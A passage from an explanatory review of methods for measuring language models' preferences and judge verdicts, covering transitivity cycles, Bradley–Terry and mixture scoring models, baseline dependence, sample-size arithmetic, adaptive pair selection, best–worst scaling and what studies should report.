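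The last row is a true cycle. With independent normal noise, one option beats another more than half the time exactly when it has the higher mean utility. So if A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, A must also beat C more than half the time. A cycle counts against both versions of the model, however much the variances differ.

The average deficit in the study combines the last three rows. Chawla and colleagues report at least one cycle. When GPT-OSS 20B had to say whom the car should hit, it chose the male athlete over the male executive, the executive over the old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. To show that cycles are common, they would have to count the sets of three in which all three majorities are too large to be due to chance. Fifty items form 19,600 sets of three, and a model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of them.

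Tests that count cycles have found fewer problems. In Buchanan and Foster's study of portfolio choices, eleven of the twelve models were consistent in at least 95.7% of the chains that could have formed a cycle, and Claude 4.5 Haiku was consistent in 85.7%. Mazeika and colleagues also found very few cycles in the largest models. But the options in both studies should be easier to rank consistently than jokes or moral dilemmas, because the portfolios differ on only two numbers and many of the outcomes Mazeika and colleagues used are far apart in value.

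### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose one of these three rankings determines each answer, with equal probability:

- debugging, kettle, translation
- kettle, translation, debugging
- translation, debugging, kettle

Debugging beats the kettle in two of the three rankings, the kettle beats the translation in two, and the translation beats debugging in two, so the win rates form a cycle even though no single ranking contains one.

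Their mixture model gives each ranking its own Bradley–Terry scores and a weight, and allows for some pure guesses. The probability that A beats B is the weighted average of its probabilities under the rankings. When they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture predicted these at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains for the isotopes and the runaway-car dilemmas. The fitted number of rankings varied from one to almost five, the maximum allowed. In tests on artificial data, the method reliably recovered up to four rankings but did worse with five.

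A fitted ranking doesn't necessarily represent a set of values. For city populations, two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third, while the ranking with the largest weight put it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as confusion about particular facts. A Thurstone model can also describe an item that sometimes ranks near the top and sometimes near the bottom, by giving it a large variance. That simpler model might explain part of the pattern, but Chawla and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

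The mixture also doesn't explain some of the violations it was meant to. For the isotopes, it needed only one ranking each for Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and OLMo 3 7B, but all three models had deficits well above chance. Item-specific variances or correlated noise could be responsible. The study shows that Bradley–Terry is often too simple, but it leaves open whether the models really switch between rankings.

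If choices violate Bradley–Terry's independence assumption, its ranking of two items can depend on which other items a researcher includes. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people's favourite colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. If the researcher asks only about red and blue, blue wins three to two. Adding green to the comparisons gives red seven wins, blue six and green two. Bradley–Terry then puts red first, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. A model that followed the first ranking 40% of the time and the second 60% of the time would produce the same reversal.

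### Judges with circular verdicts

When a judge's verdicts are circular, evaluations that compare every model with a single baseline to save money can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge prefers X's answers to Y's, Y's to Z's and Z's to X's, each 60% of the time. With X as the baseline, Z wins 60% of its comparisons and Y wins 40%, so Z looks better than Y, even though the judge prefers Y when it compares the two directly. With Y as the baseline, X looks better than Z, even though the judge prefers Z in a direct comparison.

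Chawla and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu, Ruis, Rocktäschel and Kirk in which judge models had non-transitive preferences and the resulting rankings depended on the choice of baseline. Comparing all the models with each other removes the dependence on a baseline, but the scores still depend on which models are included.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose combining such verdicts differently, using a maximal lottery. It assigns each option a probability so that no other option, or mixture of options, would beat the lottery in pairwise votes on average. An option that beats every other gets a probability of 100%, so blue would win in the colour example whether or not green took part. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, each would get a third. This treats a cycle as a lack of agreement instead of turning small errors into a winner. However, the probabilities don't measure quality, because an option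 that loses every comparison narrowly can get the same 0% as one that loses by a wide margin.

### Whether ratings avoid the problem

A model that rates each item in a fresh context never sees the other items, so they can't affect the rating. Average ratings also can't be circular, as noted earlier. Neither property makes the ratings more accurate, as Jev's answers to the yes/no questions showed. Choices based on single ratings can still violate strong stochastic transitivity, because the ratings of some items may vary more than those of others, as utilities do in the Thurstone model.

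Ratings can depend on the other items when a prompt contains several. After rating an excellent essay, a model may give the next one a lower score than if it had rated that essay by itself. Researchers can test for this as they do for choices, by having the model rate A and B with and without C and varying the order of the items.

In a related test of Jev, Rajput and colleagues put a choice between two labels in the same request as either 1 to 128 unrelated yes/no questions or one related question. The average probability of the correct label changed by less than 0.06 percentage points in all nine versions. This shows that a system can keep questions separate, but a chat model normally reads everything in its context, so one item can affect the answer to another. For example, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that the order of criteria in a rubric affected the results. The safest procedure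 is to rate each item in a separate context, although this takes more prompts, each repeating the instructions.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to keep the list of options fixed. If every model chooses from the same options, differences between models can't be due to different lists. The results then apply only to that list, and models may still react differently to it. Rajput and colleagues advise developers to recalibrate any probability threshold when the list changes, remove near-duplicates, and avoid adding unrelated options. They also suggest averaging over random subsets of the options, but haven't tested this.

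Scoring options independently makes results comparable across lists. It lowered accuracy by 8.7 points for Jev but by close to zero for Prism-1, probably because Teng and colleagues trained it specifically to score options this way. Without that training, and with the question repeated after each option, the method was 6.0 points less accurate than letter answers on Gemma and 2.9 points less accurate on Qwen. Training is an option for a developer who wants a reliable classifier, but not for a researcher measuring an existing model's preferences, because it might change them.

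Independent scores also can't reflect relations between options. Prism-1 is unsuited to answers such as "none of the above", whose correctness depends on the rest of the list. It follows Luce's rule for duplicates, so adding a second copy of an option lowers the probability of all the others. Researchers can avoid this by merging duplicates beforehand, if they can recognise them.

The remaining approach keeps the choices as they are and uses a richer scoring model. A mixture model can explain violations of IIA as well as cycles. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of guessing a person's favourite pet from the options "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, the probability of "dog" stays at one half when "feline" is added. *DeepHalo* (2026) describes a more direct method that adds terms for the effect of each option on the others, such as a decoy's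 positive effect on the option it makes look better.

Both methods have many more parameters than Bradley–Terry. For 50 items, Bradley–Terry estimates 49 score differences, while a mixture of five rankings estimates about 250 parameters. Allowing every item to affect every other requires 2,450 additional terms, not counting the joint effects of pairs of items. These terms can reproduce any set of pairwise win rates, so a good fit to pairs is no evidence for them. To test them, the researcher has to collect choices from lists of three or more items and check whether the fitted model predicts choices from lists that were not used to fit it.

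## How much data each format needs

Rating a set of items takes one question per item, while comparing every pair takes a number of questions that grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Researchers can ask fewer questions by comparing only some of the pairs, or by using a format that falls between choices and ratings, but both methods can introduce errors.

### A study of 50 tasks

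Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a model likes each of 50 tasks. Rating every task once takes 50 questions. The tasks form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, so asking about every pair in both orders takes 2,450 questions, enough to rate every task 49 times.

| Design | Questions |
|---|---|
| One rating of each task | 50 |
| Ratings with five wordings and the scale in both directions | 500 |
| Every pair in both orders | 2,450 |
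| Every pair in both orders with five wordings | 12,250 |
| 250 pairs in both orders with five wordings | 2,500 |

The transitivity tests by Chawla and colleagues were of this kind. With four wordings, even one answer to each version required 9,800 questions per model and topic. Comparisons of long texts also use more tokens per question because each prompt contains two texts.

Even 40 draws of a single pair give an imprecise estimate of a model's preference. If the true rate of choosing one option is 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or 7.9 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is 15.5 points. A model that chooses debugging in 24 of 40 draws may therefore have no preference. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes 385 draws per pair, or about 470,000 questions for all 1,225 pairs.

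A scoring model needs far fewer questions because it combines evidence from different pairs. If the tasks have similar scores, the answers are independent and Bradley–Terry holds, the 2,450 questions give a margin of error of about 0.55 log-odds for the difference between any two scores. The study can detect a preference that corresponds to a win rate of about 64%, although it asks about each pair only twice. Most of the evidence about a pair comes from comparisons with the other 48 tasks, so the estimate depends on the scoring model being accurate.

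### Asking about fewer pairs

If each task appears in ten random pairs, the study needs 250 pairs, or 500 questions if each pair is asked in both orders. The margin rises to about 1.3 log-odds, equivalent to a win rate of 79%. That is enough data to separate tasks the model likes from those it dislikes, but not to rank tasks that are close together.

Which pairs are compared matters as well as how many. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that comparing all pairs is efficient, and so is comparing a well-connected subset in which each item has only a few partners. Chains are inefficient because errors accumulate along them. If each link in a chain of 50 tasks has a standard error of 0.5, the difference between the two ends has a standard error of 0.5 × √49 = 3.5. Connecting two groups through a single pair is also a poor design. If a researcher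 compares 25 coding tasks with each other and 25 writing tasks with each other, but only one coding task with one writing task, the relative position of the two groups depends entirely on that pair.

Fitting a scoring model such as Bradley–Terry has an advantage over counting wins when some comparisons are missing, though the advantage can be small. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that the two methods gave almost identical results with all comparisons and that Bradley–Terry did slightly better with a subset.

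A few ratings can match or beat a larger number of comparisons. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, assess the abstracts of 232 conference papers.

| Procedure | Questions | Rank correlation with reviewers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each paper separately | 232 | 0.422 |
| Rate papers in groups of five | 46 | 0.388 |
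| Compare pairs and calculate Elo scores | 1,160 | 0.410 |
| Run a Swiss tournament, which pairs papers with similar records | 928 | 0.080 |

Elo took five times as many questions as separate ratings without a measurable gain. The low result for the Swiss tournament is hard to explain. The tournament scored papers by wins, ties and losses and ignored the strength of their opponents, but this alone seems unlikely to remove nearly all the correlation.

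The ratings had weaknesses too. Eighty-seven papers shared the highest score, and repeated ratings agreed poorly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.417 across three runs on a larger set. Averaging three ratings would raise the reliability to about 0.68, according to the standard formula. Rating each of the 232 papers three times would take 696 questions, still fewer than for Elo.

### Choosing pairs adaptively

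Adaptive selection uses earlier answers to find close pairs, whose results are the least predictable. Mazeika and colleagues used it for their 500 outcomes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information one answer gives about the difference between two items' scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of the items. This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.0475 for a pair in which one item wins 95% of the time, so one answer about the even pair gives about as much information as five about the other pair.

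For 50 tasks, a researcher could start with 125 random pairs in which each task appears five times, fit the scores, and add 25 pairs in each of five further rounds. Mazeika and colleagues use percentile cut-offs to choose pairs that are close in score and little tested. If too few pairs qualify, they loosen the cut-offs and then fill the remaining places at random.

Adaptive selection can distort the scores. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, simulated educational assessments with 100 items and 1,000 comparisons. All four penalties they tested greatly reduced the bias in the estimated scores when pairs were random, but only one did with Swiss pairing, an adaptive method.

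The difference probably comes from the formulas. The most common penalty depends on an item's share of wins and counts 20 wins out of 20 as 19.7. Swiss pairing matches strong items with strong opponents, so they win closer to half their comparisons and the penalty almost disappears. The penalty that worked uses an item's expected win rate against all the other items, which stays high for a strong item under Swiss pairing.

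The bias also inflates the usual measures of reliability, so an adaptive study can look more reliable than it is. According to Hamilton and Tawn, this concern led one assessment company, Digital Assess, to make its selection less adaptive, and another, No More Marking, to stop investigating its adaptive scheme. Hamilton and Tawn propose estimating the bias by simulation and subtracting it. A researcher can also set aside some random pairs to check the scores.

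Adaptive selection also affects methods that combine human votes with a judge model's verdicts. Standard methods use the human votes to correct the judge's errors, but they lose their statistical guarantees if earlier votes influence which pairs come next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that accounts for this influence. In partly simulated tests, the method's margins of error remained valid and were narrower than those from human votes alone.

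### Repeats, wordings and items

A pair needs more repeats the closer the model's choices are to an even split. If a model makes one choice 60% of the time, the majority of 11 independent draws matches that choice only about 75% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 draws. If the model makes that choice 55% of the time, reaching 95% takes about 270 draws.

An average over all pairs hides lower accuracy on the hard ones. Suppose a single draw is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs and 60% of the time on the rest. The majority of 11 draws is then right 95% of the time overall, but only 75% of the time on the hard pairs. Yagubyan's finding that 11 runs were enough for 95% agreement relies on this kind of average.

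One solution is to repeat uncertain questions more often. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) simulated two judges that rated 100 answers from 1 to 5, and estimated how many answers each judge would give a 5 more than 75% of the time. Adaptive repetition was as accurate as equal repetition, with 81% to 88% fewer calls. But one judge's ratings of some answers were split between the two ends of the scale. When the researchers used a scoring model that didn't fit this pattern, their 90% intervals contained the true number in only 13% to 23% of runs.

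Repetition reduces random error but not bias. If a wording raises the rate at which a model chooses debugging by ten percentage points, 1,000 draws with that wording will give a precise estimate of the inflated rate.

| Design for one pair | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|
| 40 draws with one wording | 12.7 points |
| 400 draws with one wording | 10.3 points |
| 40 draws spread over ten wordings | 8.5 points |

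Forty draws spread over ten wordings are therefore more informative than 400 draws from one wording. The same applies to items if the conclusion is about a whole category. Asking about the debugging task 1,000 times doesn't show whether the model likes coding in general, but asking ten times about each of 100 coding tasks might. More draws also won't remove real inconsistencies, such as those Chawla and colleagues found within a single wording and order.

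### When comparing beats scoring

For the same number of questions, the better format depends on how noisy its answers are. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, assume that a rating equals an item's true score plus normal noise with standard deviation σ(r). A comparison depends on the difference between two true scores plus noise with standard deviation σ(c). If a researcher spreads n questions evenly over d items, and n is large enough, the average squared error per item is

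ratings: σ²(r) × d/n

comparisons: C × σ²(c) × d/n

C depends on how far apart the scores are relative to the noise, but it stays within limits that don't depend on d or n. Adding items or questions therefore changes both errors in the same proportion, and which format is better depends on the noise. Shah and colleagues give only bounds for C, so in some cases their results don't show which format is better.

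For items with nearly equal scores, C is about π/4, or 0.79, so comparisons are better if σ(c) is less than 1.13 times σ(r). If a respondent formed two separate impressions and compared them, σ(c) would be 1.41 times σ(r), and comparisons would need 57% more questions than ratings. For comparisons to be better, seeing the items together has to reduce this noise by more than about a fifth. The reduction has to be larger when scores are far apart, because the results are then more predictable.

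People often make fewer errors when they choose between items than when they give numerical answers. In seven experiments reported in 2015, Shah and colleagues had online workers either compare items or give numerical answers, which the researchers then converted into choices. Direct choices had fewer errors in six of the experiments. For the areas of circles, the error rate was 6% for direct choices and 17% for converted answers. The exception was advertising slogans, where the rates were 44% and 42%. Choosing was also faster in all seven experiments, though this advantage may not carry over to language models.

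Recent models can also benefit from comparing items instead of rating them. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 4,897 records with human ratings. In all three sets of results for each model, pairwise comparisons agreed with the human order more often than ratings from 1 to 7 did, by 0.04 to 4.2 percentage points.

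Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers. Preferences have no answer key, but a researcher can compare how much each format's results vary with the wording. This comparison won't reveal errors that are the same under every wording.

### Formats between choices and ratings

In best–worst scaling, the respondent sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. One answer thus settles five of the six pairs and leaves only B against C open. An item's usual score is

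score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

If debugging appears in eight sets and is chosen as best in five and worst in one, it scores (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) recommends 1.5 to 2 sets per item, or 75 to 100 sets for 50 tasks.

Their experiment compared best–worst scaling with nine-point ratings of how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were. People gave about 64,000 answers in each format. The researchers split the answers into random halves, scored each half and correlated the results. This split-half reliability was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% as many answers. The gap was larger for complicated phrases. For phrases with a negation, reliability was 0.91 for best–worst scaling and 0.78 for ratings.

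The advantage may be smaller for language models. When the same person rated a term twice, the ratings differed 37% of the time, and more often after a longer interval. A model that starts each question in a fresh context doesn't drift over time in this way. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) uses a language model for best–worst scaling of emotional intensity, but the reliability figures above come from human annotators.

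Best–worst scaling is subject to position bias, as pairwise choices are, but has four positions to balance instead of two. An item's score also depends on the other items in its sets, and choices from four items may violate IIA. The scores are only relative, even if a researcher converts them to a familiar scale. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) maps 718 human best–worst judgments of praise onto a scale from 1 to 7 to compare them with models' ratings. A 7 on such a scale marks the most intense praise in the collection, which may be less intense than praise can be.

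A graded comparison asks how much better one item is than the other. If the noise is the same as in a plain choice, an exact answer gives as much information as about 1.6 plain choices when the pair is evenly matched, and more than seven when one item wins 98% of the time. Real scales capture less because they have only a few steps and end at "much better". The extra detail helps measure how far apart the items are, but it may not change their ranking. In the evaluation of the language model Command A, people compared pairs of responses on a five-step scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. *Command A* (2025) reports that using all five steps instead of counting wins and ties did not change the ranking of the models.

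Graded comparisons have position bias, and respondents may disagree about what "much better" means. Matching the options for desirability, as in the personality questionnaire described earlier, addresses neither problem.

A judge can also rate two answers side by side, as in the RewardBench tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier. For three of their four judges, this was more accurate on MT-Bench than rating each answer separately. The table shows each judge's best accuracy on MT-Bench.

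| Judge | Separate ratings | Side-by-side ratings | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.5% | 82.6% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 80.4% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 81.6% | 80.9% | 75.4% |

Side-by-side ratings also depended less on an explanation. Without one, Prometheus's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4% when it chose between answers, but rose from 78.3% to 80.9% when it rated them side by side. These figures use probability-weighted averages.

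This format needs as many questions as pairwise comparison and has the same position bias. An answer's score can also depend on which answer it is paired with, so a 6 from one pair may not equal a 6 from another. Rating larger groups takes fewer questions but has similar problems. When Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini rate papers in groups of five, a paper's position in the prompt still affected its score after they randomised the order.

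### What to report

Hamilton and Tawn complain that studies of comparative judgement often don't state which penalty they used and seldom publish their data and code. Another team can check a study only if the report includes:

- **Items:** their number, their full text and how the researchers selected them.
- **Pairs or sets:** how many the study used, the smallest number of comparisons for any item, and whether the researchers fixed the selection in advance or adapted it. For adaptive selection, the report should also give the rule for choosing pairs and the rule for stopping.
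- **Questions:** every wording, order and set of labels, with the number of draws for each combination. "40 draws" could mean 40 repeats of one prompt or one answer to each of 40 prompts.
- **Model:** the exact version, date, client, temperature and reasoning setting.
- **Unusable answers:** the number of refusals, neutral answers and unreadable replies, and how the researchers counted them.
- **Response bias:** for choices, how often the answer followed the position or label, compared with the rate expected by chance. For ratings, the full distribution of scores and the share of ties.
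- **Scoring:** the scoring model, the type and strength of any penalty, and the zero point.
- **Uncertainty:** the margin of error for differences between scores, and whether the calculation treats draws, wordings or items as independent.
- **Fit:** predicted and observed win rates for pairs that the researchers left out of the fit.
- **Reliability:** the measure and the amount of data behind it. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) points out that split-half reliability describes scores from half the answers, so the full data should do better. By the standard formula, 0.91 for the halves implies about 0.95 for the whole.
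- **Human reference scores:** their own reliability, which limits how well any model can agree with them. Huang and Zhou estimate that noise in the reviewers' scores would hold even a perfect method to a correlation of about 0.95 on their 232 papers and 0.82 on a broader set.
- **Raw data:** every prompt and complete reply, along with the code that turns them into scores.
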